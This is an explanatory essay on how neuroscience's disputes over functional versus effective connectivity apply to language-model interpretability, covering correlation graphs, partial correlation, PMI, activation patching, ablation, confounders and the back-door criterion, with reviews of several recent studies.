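# Reading causes from activations: what neuroscience's effective connectivity disputes teach AI interpretability

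## Three meanings of connectivity, in brains and in language models

Brain connectivity is the pattern of links between the units of a nervous system, which may be single neurons, groups of neurons or whole regions. A link can mean that two units are physically connected, that their activity rises and falls together, or that activity in one causes activity in the other. Neuroscientists often have only recordings of the activity, and since the 1980s they have argued over how much they can infer about causes from these recordings. A similar argument has arisen in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model produces a great many internal numbers while it processes a text, and some methods use how those numbers vary together to infer which part of the model influences which.

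### What fMRI and electrophysiology record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue uses more energy, so more blood flows to it. The scanner detects this haemodynamic response because haemoglobin's magnetic properties depend on whether it is carrying oxygen. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues, 2019) puts the peak of the response at three to six seconds after the neurons fire, and the lag differs between regions and between people. Scanners generally take less than one image per second, although newer protocols reach about ten, with noisier data. The signal changes by only 1 to 2% in grey matter at the weaker field strengths. Each image gives one value per voxel, a block of tissue some millimetres across that contains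 a great many neurons. A single voxel is not a biologically meaningful part of the brain, so researchers group voxels into regions of interest before they ask which region influences which. It is also hard to tell what one region sends to another, because the signal mainly reflects the synaptic input that drives a group of neurons and only to a lesser degree the group's own firing, according to the 2012 review *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*.

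Electrophysiology records electrical activity. A microelectrode close to a neuron registers its spikes, the brief pulses by which neurons signal to one another. The 2015 review *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings* notes that each spike lasts less than two milliseconds. An electrode further from any single cell picks up the local field potential, to which many cells contribute. Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) mainly pick up the slow synaptic potentials of large cortical populations. Recordings that separate single neurons' spikes cover few neurons. In 1991, the neurophysiologists Aertsen and Gerstein wrote in *Dynamic Aspects of Neuronal Cooperativity* that a laboratory could record at most about 30 neurons separately and at the same time in a working brain. Arrays now record far more, but still a small share of the neurons that take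 part in any task.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring between neurons (synapses) and between regions (fibre tracts). Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of two units, and correlation is its most common measure. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one unit on another.

*Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) describes each kind of connectivity as a matrix with a row and a column for every unit. The structural matrix is sparse, because most pairs of units have no direct connection, and directed, because a synapse transmits from one neuron to the next. The functional matrix is full, because a researcher can compute a correlation for any pair, connected or not, and symmetric, because the correlation of A with B equals that of B with A. The effective matrix is full but not symmetric,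 because A may affect B strongly while B has little effect on A.

A wiring diagram is not enough to determine which neurons influence which. *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* (Colombo and Weinberger, 2017) quotes a neuroscientist's remark that biologists have long had the full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and more than 7,000 connections, and can hardly predict its behaviour. Correlation is not enough either. According to *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation* (Reid, Headley and colleagues, 2019), a significant fMRI correlation between two regions, after correction for artefacts such as head motion, supports the conclusion that the regions interact, directly or through others and in an unknown direction, or that they share interactions with other regions, or both. Correlations still provide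 weak evidence about causes. If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, the most likely arrangement is that A and B both influence C.

The terms "functional connectivity" and "effective connectivity" come from recordings of several neurons at once. McIntosh (2010) traces both terms to 1987 work by Aertsen and co-workers, and their use in imaging to papers by Karl Friston from 1993 and 1994. The basic tool of the early work was the cross-correlogram, a count of how often one neuron fires at each delay before or after a spike in another. According to Aertsen and Gerstein, a peak in the cross-correlogram can come from a stimulus that changes the firing of both neurons, input to both from an unrecorded neuron, or a direct connection between the two.

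*Dynamics of Neuronal Firing Correlation* (Aertsen, Gerstein and colleagues, 1989) gives a method for removing the stimulus's share of the correlation between two neurons. The method uses recordings in which the same stimulus is repeated many times. For every pair of moments after the stimulus begins, it counts how often neuron A fired at one moment and neuron B at the other. It then subtracts the count expected if the two neurons responded to the stimulus independently, which is the product of their average firing at those moments, and scales the result by the variability of both. Applied to spike trains from simulated circuits, the method recovered the known circuitry. The paper nevertheless keeps "effective connectivity" in quotation marks. It says that the inverse problem, working back from spike trains to the circuit, has no unique solution, and that the term is shorthand for a whole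 class of circuits that would produce the same recordings. The paper aims to find the simplest circuit in that class.

The two terms were close to synonyms in that usage. Aertsen and Gerstein contrasted "functional (or effective) connectivity" with anatomy, and their main finding was that it changes while the anatomy stays the same. They recorded eight neurons in a cat's visual cortex while a bar of light moved across the animal's field of view. After they corrected for the stimulus's effect on each neuron, the pattern of joint firing differed between the bar's two opposite directions of motion.

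*Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Friston, 2009) defines functional connectivity as statistical dependency between the responses of brain regions over time, and effective connectivity as the directed influence of one region on another. Friston argues that measuring an influence requires a model of how it comes about. He therefore counts dynamic causal modelling, which fits equations for hidden neural activity and its measurement, as a method for effective connectivity. He counts Granger causality, despite its name, as a method for functional connectivity, because it tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another.

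Researchers have never fully agreed on what "effective" connectivity means. Reid and colleagues report that some use the term to mean a direct connection, rather than one through a third region, and others to mean a connection with a direction. The broad sense, any causal influence of one unit on another, direct or indirect, is the easiest to apply to AI models.

### The parts of a language model

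Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier position and brings in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP is a small network of artificial neurons that processes each position separately.

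Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that if *h* is the vector at some position, a typical layer computes

*h* ← *h* + attention(*h*), then *h* ← *h* + MLP(*h*),

where the attention term also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It carries information from layer to layer, and a head in a late layer can use what an MLP in an early layer added, because the layers between have passed the sum along. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One trip from input to output is a forward pass.

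A unit's activations are the numbers it produces during a forward pass. A component is any part of the model that a researcher treats as one unit, such as a neuron, a head or a layer. Choosing components is difficult. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal interpretability, points out that the properties a human would recognise often correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, rather than to single neurons. Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Each feature is a direction, usually named after the texts on which it is most active. The survey classes SAEs as correlational.

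All three kinds of connectivity have counterparts in language models. The structural connectivity is the model's weights, the fixed numbers it acquired in training, which anyone with the model file can read exactly. But knowing that a connection exists is even less informative than in the worm, because the residual stream gives nearly every component a path to nearly every later one. The strength of the link between two token positions also varies, because the attention heads compute it anew for each text, much as the cat's neurons regrouped while their anatomy stayed fixed.

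Functional connectivity in a model is the correlation, or any other dependence, between the activations of two components over many tokens or prompts. Effective connectivity is what happens to one component, or to the output, when a researcher changes another and lets the rest of the computation run. Mueller and colleagues treat the network of computations inside a model as a causal graph and measure the influence of a component *z* by its indirect effect. They pick some measure *m* of the output, such as the probability of a certain answer to input *x*. They run the model once with *z* at its natural value *z*₁, run it again with *z* forced to another value *z*₂, and take the difference:

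IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

The "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes, as distinct from one that arises by itself. Three interventions are in common use:

- Ablation removes a unit's contribution or replaces it with a reference value, such as the unit's average over many inputs.
- Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, for instance by copying a layer's activation from "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" to see whether the model answers "Rome".
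- Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, in order to push the output towards, say, politeness.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using refusal as an example. Suppose an activation is high on prompts that a chat model refuses and low on prompts it answers.

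The question at the level of association is whether the activation predicts refusal, which recorded runs are enough to answer. If it does, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the activation may have no causal effect. An earlier layer might respond to some other property of the prompt, such as violent wording, that raises the activation and separately leads to refusal. Violent wording would then be a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together.

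At the level of intervention, the question is whether the model refuses more often when a researcher sets the activation high. Researchers answer it by setting the activation over a range of prompts and comparing refusal rates. A positive result holds for those prompts and that way of setting the activation. Other parts of the model may also be able to produce refusal, and the effect may differ under a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals).

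A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as whether a model that gave a harmful answer to a particular prompt would have refused if a certain activation had been higher. Pearl's method has three steps: infer the background conditions from the actual case, change the one variable, and work out the result with the background held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are therefore reworded claims about interventions. This seems too strict for the narrowest case, because a researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else as it was, which nobody can do with a brain. Their objection is stronger for claims about a human concept such as honesty, or claims that no other part of the model could have played the same role.

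Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Yet many common interpretability terms are causal. Writing that a circuit "computes" a function, that a head "mediates" a behaviour or that a feature "controls" a capability asserts causal influence inside the model. Joshi and colleagues graded both methods and wording by level, roughly as follows.

| Level | Evidence it needs | Wording that signals it |
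|---|---|---|
| Association | Recorded activity: classifiers trained on activations, records of when a feature is active | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable" |
| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests that a component is necessary, proofs that a mechanism is the only one | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

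Their pilot study applied this scale to 186 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% had wording above the level of the method. The figure falls to 47% if phrases that may be mere convention are not counted. Most of the gaps were of one level, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". Of the 36 claims that rested on observation alone, 23 used the wording of the counterfactual level. Many researchers also write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable". Language models did most of the grading and agreed with one another only moderately, and humans set up checks against the original papers for just 12 of the 50. The study warns against reading the numbers as a sign that the findings are unreliable, and the numbers are better evidence of how a reader might be misled than of how often anyone was wrong.

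The difference between information that can be read from a model's activations and information the model uses can matter in practice. For example, a simple classifier can read a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, with more than 97% accuracy, but that accuracy does not show how much BERT relies on the information. Researchers removed one linguistic property at a time from the activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. The drop in performance did not correlate with how accurately a classifier could read the property.

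Inferring influence from activations that vary together means moving from association to intervention, or, in the older terms, from functional to effective connectivity. Neuroscientists have made this inference for decades and know a good deal about how it fails. Some of their errors come from blood flow and from neurons that no electrode recorded. A language model has no blood flow, and all of its activations can be recorded. Which errors of brain connectivity research recur when we infer influence from a language model's activations, which change form, and which disappear?

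## Connectivity graphs computed from activation statistics

### From a table of activations to a graph

Neuroscientists usually present functional connectivity as a graph, in which each unit is a node and an edge joins two units whose activity is strongly related. Several groups have built similar graphs for language models. They start from a table with one column for each unit and one row for each time they recorded all the units, usually at a single token. They then make five choices to turn this table into a graph.

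To compute a connectivity graph, researchers first choose the units and the inputs. Units may be neurons, attention heads or SAE features. An attention head outputs a vector, so researchers who want one number per head have to reduce the vector to, for example, its length. Correlations over the tokens of one text describe how the model processes that text, while correlations over a large mixed corpus describe an average over many kinds of text. The mixed corpus is the nearest equivalent of a resting-state scan, in which a person lies in the scanner with no task.

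Next comes a statistic for every pair of units. The most common is the Pearson correlation. If *h*ᵢₖ is the activation of unit *i* in row *k*, and *h̄*ᵢ is the unit's mean, then

*r*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (*h*ᵢₖ − *h̄*ᵢ)(*h*ⱼₖ − *h̄*ⱼ) / √[ Σₖ (*h*ᵢₖ − *h̄*ᵢ)² · Σₖ (*h*ⱼₖ − *h̄*ⱼ)² ].

Partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two units after we subtract from each of them whatever the other units in the table can linearly predict. It comes from the inverse of the covariance matrix. With γᵢⱼ for the entries of that inverse,

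partial *r*ᵢⱼ = −γᵢⱼ / √(γᵢᵢ γⱼⱼ).

The inverse exists only if the table has more rows than columns. With fewer rows, researchers have to add an assumption, for instance that most pairs of units have no connection.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) suits SAE features, most of which are inactive at any given token. It compares how often two features are active together with how often they would be if they were independent:

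PMI(*i*, *j*) = log₂ [ P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) P(*j*)) ].

A PMI of 0 means that the features coincide as often as independent features would, and a PMI of 3 means eight times as often.

All of these statistics give a number for every pair of nodes, so the researcher sets a threshold and keeps as edges either a fixed share of the strongest pairs or the pairs with values so high that shuffled data would rarely produce them. Finally, the researcher chooses how to summarise the graph. A node's degree is its number of edges, and a hub is a node with a very high degree. The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. The average path length is the number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. Algorithms can also divide the graph into modules, which are groups of nodes with many edges inside the group and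 few to the rest of the graph.

### Direct and total influence

A chain of three units is enough to separate these statistics from influence. Suppose that X drives Y and Y drives Z:

X = *e*₁, Y = X + *e*₂, Z = Y + *e*₃,

where each *e* is independent noise with variance 1. (A language model computes the same numbers each time it reads the same text, so there everything else in the text that affects a unit plays the part of the noise.) The variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3, and the covariance of X and Z is 1. Their correlation is therefore 1/√3, or 0.58. The inverse covariance matrix is

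| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Y | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Z | 0 | −1 | 1 |

and the zero for X and Z makes their partial correlation zero. A graph of correlations has an edge between X and Z, and a graph of partial correlations has none.

If someone raises X by 1 from outside, Y and Z each rise by 1. X has no direct influence on Z, meaning that Z does not respond to X while Y is held fixed. But X's total influence on Z, with everything in between free to respond, is 1. The partial correlation correctly shows the absence of direct influence but does not measure total influence, so the missing edge does not mean that steering X would leave Z unchanged.

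Whether a connection looks direct also depends on which units were recorded. If nobody had recorded Y, its contribution could not be subtracted, and X and Z would look directly connected. Neither statistic gives the direction or the size of an influence. The correlation between X and Z is the same in both directions, although raising Z does not change X. If the noise on Z had a variance of 98 instead of 1, the correlation would drop to 0.10, but raising X by 1 would still raise Z by 1.

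### Small-world graphs from networks that are not small-world

The false edge between X and Z creates a triangle that is not in the chain. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* explains that if one unit correlates positively with two others, and the squares of those correlations add up to more than 1, then the other two must also correlate positively. In the chain, the squared correlations of Y with X and with Z are 1/2 and 2/3, which add up to more than 1, so X and Z must correlate positively.

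Extra triangles distort one of the best-known summaries of a brain graph. A small-world network combines many triangles with short paths, and neuroscientists have linked small-world organisation to intelligence. A common index of it is

(*C* / *C*rand) / (*L* / *L*rand),

where *C* is the clustering coefficient, *L* the average path length, and "rand" marks the values for a random graph of the same size. A random network scores about 1.

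Schmittmann, Jahfari and colleagues (2015), in *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data*, tested how well correlations recover the small-world index. They simulated networks of about 2,000 nodes, whereas earlier benchmarks with simulated fMRI data had at most 50 regions. They built networks with and without small-world structure and with and without hubs, generated up to 10,000 time points of activity from each, and tried to recover the network from that activity. They kept as many of the strongest pairs as the true network had edges, and also tried 20% more and 20% fewer, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the results. Pairwise correlation overestimated the small-world index of every network, including a random one whose true index was 1.02. It also split connected networks into as many as 1,000 disconnected parts. More data hardly improved its ability to find the true edges.

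Partial correlation estimates that assumed a sparse network did much better. Given enough data, they recovered more than three quarters of the true edges in networks without hubs, but fewer than half in networks with hubs. The true networks were themselves undirected patterns of partial correlation, so the simulation tested how well the methods recovered direct association, not influence.

*Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (2012) similarly concluded that the usual way of building functional graphs has a strong inherent bias towards small-world properties. One remedy is a better null model, the artificial graph that supplies the "random" values in the index. Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, studied graphs of correlated brain anatomy, which are already more clustered than random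 graphs. They argue that a null made by shuffling the edges is a poor benchmark for such graphs, and compared it with alternatives such as graphs built by correlating randomised input data.

AI research now has this problem too. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) computed small-world indices for six language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. An attention head's query vectors help determine where it attends. They compared heads by how similarly these vectors varied over a few hundred reasoning questions, and used the strongest 25% of pairs as the edges of a graph. Models that predicted the correct answers better had a higher index, from 0.92 for Llama-3.2-1B to 1.82 for Qwen3-14B on the easier questions. During the training of Pythia-6.9B, the index rose from 0.68 to 1.01.

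The study built its null graphs by swapping edges while keeping each node's degree. This is a form of the shuffling that Hosseini and Kesler advise against, and the study cites them for it. The study does not rule out a bias that grows as heads become more strongly correlated. Such a bias could produce the trend across models, although a constant one could not. We would want to see the same trend against a null made from randomised activations before attributing it to small-world structure.

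Huang and colleagues present the index as a signature of reasoning performance, which is a descriptive claim. They also used the graph to choose which weights to delete from a model. Sparing heads that connected mostly within their own module preserved performance better than rival schemes, with perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) up to 20% lower. The graph is evidently a useful guide to which heads matter, but deleting weights in bulk cannot show whether its edges represent influence between heads.

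### Correlation graphs of neurons and heads

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, built a separate graph for each passage of text. They ran models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens, took the residual stream at one layer, and correlated every pair of its entries over the tokens of the passage. For each model they collected about 10,000 graphs and trained a simple network to predict a passage's perplexity from its graph. On passages held back from training, the graphs explained 85 to 91% of the variation in perplexity in three small models, compared with 39 to 43% for predictors that used the activations themselves. Graphs that kept only the strongest 1% of edges still explained more than 60%.

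The correlations between units contain a lot of information about how well the model is doing on a text. Part of the advantage may come from the size of the input, because a graph for Pythia-160M has about 600,000 entries, while the layer it comes from has 768 units. Either way, prediction from recorded activity is evidence only of association.

Zheng and colleagues then intervened on five Qwen2.5 models by setting 1% of the units in a middle layer to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Zeroing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the most active units lowered it by at least 20%, and zeroing the hubs of the correlation graph lowered it by between 45% and 70%. The researchers conclude that the models actively use their topological structure.

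The zeroing experiment shows that the hub units matter to the layers above, but it cannot show that the model uses the graph's edges, because units in the same graph cannot influence one another. A transformer computes all the entries of a layer's output in parallel from the layer below, and they affect only later layers. This also holds across tokens when the text is fixed in advance, as these passages were. An activation in layer 10 can affect layer 11 at a later token, but it could affect layer 10 at a later token only if the model were generating the text and taking its own output as input. Effective connectivity between any two units in the graph was therefore exactly zero, however strongly they correlated, and the correlations must come from shared input from the lower layers.

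In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons instead of pairs. They used independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method in fMRI analysis that treats the recorded signals as mixtures of statistically independent sources. ICA factors the table of signals X as X = AS, where S holds the sources and A holds the weight of each source in each signal. Neurons with a large weight on the same source form a "functional network".

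The study applied ICA to the MLP outputs of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. It extracted ten template networks from 100 texts, then searched for them in 100 others. A network matched a template if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the neurons in the two combined. GPT-2 had many matches, but in ChatGLM3-6B half of the templates had no match in any kind of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few to capture them. Alternatively, the networks may be less stable in ChatGLM3-6B.

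Before any masking, GPT-2 sorted news articles by topic with 86% accuracy. Masking all ten networks, which contain less than 2% of the neurons, reduced this to 56%, while masking 15% of the neurons at random left it at 85%. The effect varied greatly between networks. Masking one with 36 neurons lowered accuracy to 57%, while masking another with 37 made almost no difference. In the reverse experiment, GPT-2 still reached 85% with all but 830 of its 9,216 neurons masked.

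These groups can span several layers, so some of their members may influence others. But ICA does not identify which, and masking a whole group does not test for such influence. Random neurons are also a weak comparison. Neurons whose output varies widely tend to get large weights in A, and the experiment on the Qwen models showed that silencing the most active units is damaging in itself. In the two larger models, scores fell to zero or close to it on most tasks, including two-choice tasks, where guessing would be right half the time. The models could no longer produce a usable answer, so the experiment gives little information about what any one network does. *FNF* (2026) avoids these difficulties by using ICA networks only descriptively. It compares them to determine whether two models belong to the same family, which does not require knowing what influences what.

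*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares structural and functional connectivity between attention heads. The structural measure uses only the weights and estimates how strongly the directions that one head writes into the residual stream match the directions that a later head reads. The functional measure is the correlation between the lengths of two heads' output vectors over a mixed corpus. A second version of the functional measure first removes the part of each length that the overall size of the residual stream predicts, because all heads in a layer read the same stream.

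Across all pairs of heads that the weights connect, the correlation between functional connectivity and the wiring measured from the weights was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M, although it reached 0.40 in Pythia's early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, each set of four heads in a layer shares some of its weights. Heads in the same set correlated at 0.36 on average, and heads in different sets of the same layer at 0.18. Heads in one layer run in parallel, so none of this correlation comes from one head influencing another.

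Li and colleagues also compared their graph for GPT-2 Small with a circuit that earlier researchers had found by activation patching. The circuit has 26 heads in seven roles, and GPT-2 uses it to predict which of two people a sentence will name next. They divided the correlation graph into modules without using any information about the circuit, then measured the agreement between modules and roles on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.05 for a model with random weights and about 0.17 for shuffled role labels, so the modules partly grouped the heads by role. This grouping does not identify the circuit's connections, because influence in a circuit runs largely between heads with different roles, which the grouping puts in different modules. Li and colleagues report no interventions. They describe functional connectivity as correlational and offer it as a source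 of hypotheses for patching experiments.

### Co-activation of features in models of cells

The most detailed graphs of this kind come from biology. Geneformer is a transformer whose input is a cell, with genes as tokens, ordered by how active they are in that cell. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and obtained 82,525 features in total, though a different SAE might have produced a different set. More than half of the 82,525 features matched an entry in databases of known gene functions.

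Kendiukhov computed the PMI of every pair of features in the same layer over about 4 million token positions, kept the pairs that passed a permutation test, and divided each layer's graph into modules. There were 141 modules, 6 to 12 per layer, with recognisable themes such as cell division, metabolism and immune signalling. The modules are informative about what the model represents together, but they are not mechanisms, because features in the same layer cannot influence one another. Kendiukhov also warns against inferring much from a feature's membership of a module. When a handful of modules contains at least 96% of a layer's features, almost every feature shares a module with something meaningful.

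A second analysis paired features from different layers, where influence is possible. A feature counted as an "information highway" if its PMI with at least one feature in a later layer exceeded 3. By this test, 97.4 to 99.8% of features were highways. The paper describes this result as information flow, but PMI cannot support a claim of influence. The test is also easy to pass, because a feature needs a PMI above 3 with only one of some 4,600 candidates. The highest PMI values necessarily belong to rare features. Two features cannot coincide more often than the rarer one is active, so their PMI is at most log₂(1/P), where P is the frequency of the more common feature. The paper's example of a strong link has a PMI of 10.62, so both features must have been active at no more than about 320 of the 500,000 positions analyzed.

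Kendiukhov did intervene on individual features, zeroing each of 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 one at a time. This changed the model's output more for genes related to the feature than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. The experiment tested each feature's effect on the output and supports the labels, but it did not test the edges between features.

Kendiukhov also tested whether the model had learned which genes control which, using data from experiments that turn down one gene in living cells. For 92 of 100 such genes, at least one SAE feature responded to the change. But only 3 of 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, produced a response that matched the genes they are known to control. Training the SAE on more kinds of tissue raised the number to 5. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has learned which genes are active together but little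 about which regulate which. This conclusion is about causes in the cell, not inside the model, and the two are easy to confuse when a graph of the model is labeled with gene names.

Two follow-up studies did test edges, by ablating features and recording what happened to features in later layers. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared the resulting connections with the PMI graph and found that 91 to 95% of the affected features were the same. It presents this as validation, but none of the features it ablated were source features in the PMI comparison, so no edge could appear in both. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated 4,065 layer 5 features one at a time and found 1,393,850 effects above its threshold, an average of 343 per feature. These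 effects include both direct and indirect influences. Comparing PMI with ablation on the same feature pairs would show how well PMI predicts ablation effects.

### What a graph of a model has to declare

Researchers can build many different graphs from one transformer, and a result about hubs or modules may depend on which graph they chose. The workshop paper *A Path Already Walked* (2026) proposes that anyone making a claim about such a graph should first specify a "contract" that states which components are nodes, how effects become edges, which prompts were used, what the null model is, and what behaviour the graph should help predict. If the effects have signs or directions, the researcher should also explain what happened to them. Without such a contract, the paper argues, claims about small-worldness or modularity "mainly report preprocessing choices".

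The null model should preserve the architecture, edge density, node degrees and layer order. Swapping edges, as Huang and colleagues did, preserves density and degrees but ignores layers. Since heads in the same layer correlate in any transformer, a graph could differ from that null because of its architecture alone. The random-weight model in *Transformer Connectomics* is a better control in this respect because it has the same architecture but is untrained.

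The paper reports no experiments, but it lists eight hypotheses, each with a result that would count against it. For example, one hypothesis is that hubs in a transformer form a densely connected core. This fails if the hubs are no more interconnected than in a null network with the same degrees, or if they overlap with independently identified important components only as much as chance would predict.

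It also works out a measure of effective connectivity that uses derivatives in place of correlations. For an earlier component A and a later component B,

EC(A → B) = average over prompts of ‖*J*(*x*)‖²,

where the Jacobian *J*(*x*) is the table of derivatives of B's activations with respect to A's on prompt *x*, and the double bars mean that one squares all the entries and adds them up. Unlike correlation, the measure has a direction. In the chain above it is 1 from X to Z and 0 from Z to X. If Y stays fixed while one takes the derivative, the value from X to Z becomes 0, so the same tool can measure total or direct influence. Squaring discards the sign, and with it the difference between a component that excites another and one that suppresses it.

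The paper calls this measure a local proxy for effective connectivity and "not an intervention". A derivative describes the response to a vanishingly small change, whereas patching makes a large one. If a neuron outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess, the derivative at an input of 0 is 0 and the measure shows no influence. But patching the input to 3 makes the neuron output 2. The paper's first recommended benchmark would build one graph from activation correlations and another from patching, using the same components and prompts, and test whether either predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple count of components.

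## Shared causes and unrecorded variables

Two units in the same layer of a transformer can correlate strongly even though neither influences the other, because the layers below drive both. This problem is harder in neuroscience because researchers do not record most of what drives a pair of neurons. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, argue that unrecorded common inputs prevent researchers from inferring causes from brain recordings, however sophisticated the analysis.

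### The argument from common inputs

Mehler and Kording begin by noting that an electrode array may pick up only a few hundred neurons, each of which receives input from many unrecorded neurons. fMRI and EEG cover more of the brain, but different patterns of firing can add up to the same signal. Mehler and Kording see no reason to think that the recorded variables matter more than the unrecorded ones.

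An unrecorded variable can imitate any connection. Suppose neuron A influences neuron B. The same recordings could occur without any connection from A to B if a hidden third neuron drove A and affected B exactly as A would have. A common input can therefore make two unconnected neurons look connected, whichever algorithm the researcher uses.

A better algorithm cannot help, because the missing information is not in the data. Mehler and Kording show this with a linear model. Let *x*ₜ list the activity of all *N* neurons at time *t*, and let the matrix *W* hold the strength of every connection:

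*x*ₜ = *W x*ₜ₋₁ + noise.

The researcher records only *K* signals, *y*ₜ = *M x*ₜ, where *M* describes how much each neuron contributes to each signal. The covariance between the signals at one moment and at the moment before is then

*R* = *M W V M*ᵀ,

where *V* is the covariance matrix of all *N* neurons. *R* contains *K*² numbers, while *W* contains *N*² unknowns. With 1,000 neurons and two signals, that makes four equations for a million unknowns. Longer recordings and more subjects make the four numbers more precise, but they add no equations.

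The count proves that the recordings do not determine the wiring, but it does not show how large the false correlations are likely to be. That depends on how many inputs two neurons share. A rough calculation also supports Mehler and Kording here, because a 5% overlap in inputs produces a stronger correlation than a real connection does. The calculation assumes that each neuron adds up 1,000 independent inputs of equal strength. If two neurons share 50 of those inputs, they correlate at 50/1,000, or 0.05. If they share none but one neuron is itself among the other's 1,000 inputs, they correlate at 1/√1,000, or about 0.03.

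Mehler and Kording also cite a simulation in which hiding 20% of the neurons lowered the quality of the reconstructed network from 100% to 70%, where guessing would score 50%. The quality declines gradually, but the loss is already severe with 80% of the neurons recorded, and no recording of a mammal's brain comes close to that coverage.

Mehler and Kording argue that confounding would remain even if brain activity varied along only a few dimensions. A small sample of neurons could then represent the rest, but all the neurons that make up a dimension would confound one another. They also question whether averages over a region follow laws of their own, as the temperature and pressure of a gas do, so that nobody needs to track the individual parts. Gas molecules collide at random, whereas each neuron interacts with a largely fixed set of partners, and Mehler and Kording know of no study showing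 that such averages work for networks that compute as brains do.

### A brain state that reverses the sign

A common cause can also reverse the apparent sign of an influence, an effect called Simpson's paradox. In Mehler and Kording's example, neuron A excites neuron B, and the brain switches between two states, such as two levels of attention. In one state, activity is high in A and low in B, and in the other it is the opposite.

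Some invented numbers show how this works. In one state A averages 10 spikes per second and B averages 4. In the other, A averages 4 and B averages 10. The states are equally common. Within each state both neurons have a variance of 4, and each extra spike per second in A adds half a spike per second to B, which gives a covariance of 2 and a correlation of 0.50. The covariance over the whole recording is the covariance within the states plus the covariance of the state averages:

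2 + (3 × −3) = −7.

The variances grow to 4 + 9 = 13, so the overall correlation is −7/13, or −0.54. A researcher who did not know about the states would expect stimulating A to suppress B, but it would excite B.

Mehler and Kording think that the field's vocabulary encourages such mistakes. "Connectivity" implies a connection and "flow" implies that something moves, but the underlying calculations are correlations or predictions. They prefer "improvement in predictive power" or "interregional signal correlations". One of their examples of misleading wording is from a 2008 paper that Kording co-wrote, which said that connectivity methods had revealed a great deal about interactions between brain structures. It could have said only that the activity of some neurons helps to predict the activity of others. They also blame journals and reviewers, who tend to treat purely descriptive results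 as a collection of meaningless facts, so authors use verbs such as "drive" and "promote". A recent example from interpretability is the "information highways" that Kendiukhov found by counting how often features coincide.

### What adjustment can remove

Researchers who cannot run an experiment usually try to adjust for confounders. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter, set out when this works. Draw every cause as an arrow. A back-door path from X to Y is a path that starts with an arrow into X, such as X ← C → Y. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X influences. The effect of setting X then follows from recorded data alone:

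P(*Y* = *y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σ_z P(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*, *Z* = *z*) P(*Z* = *z*).

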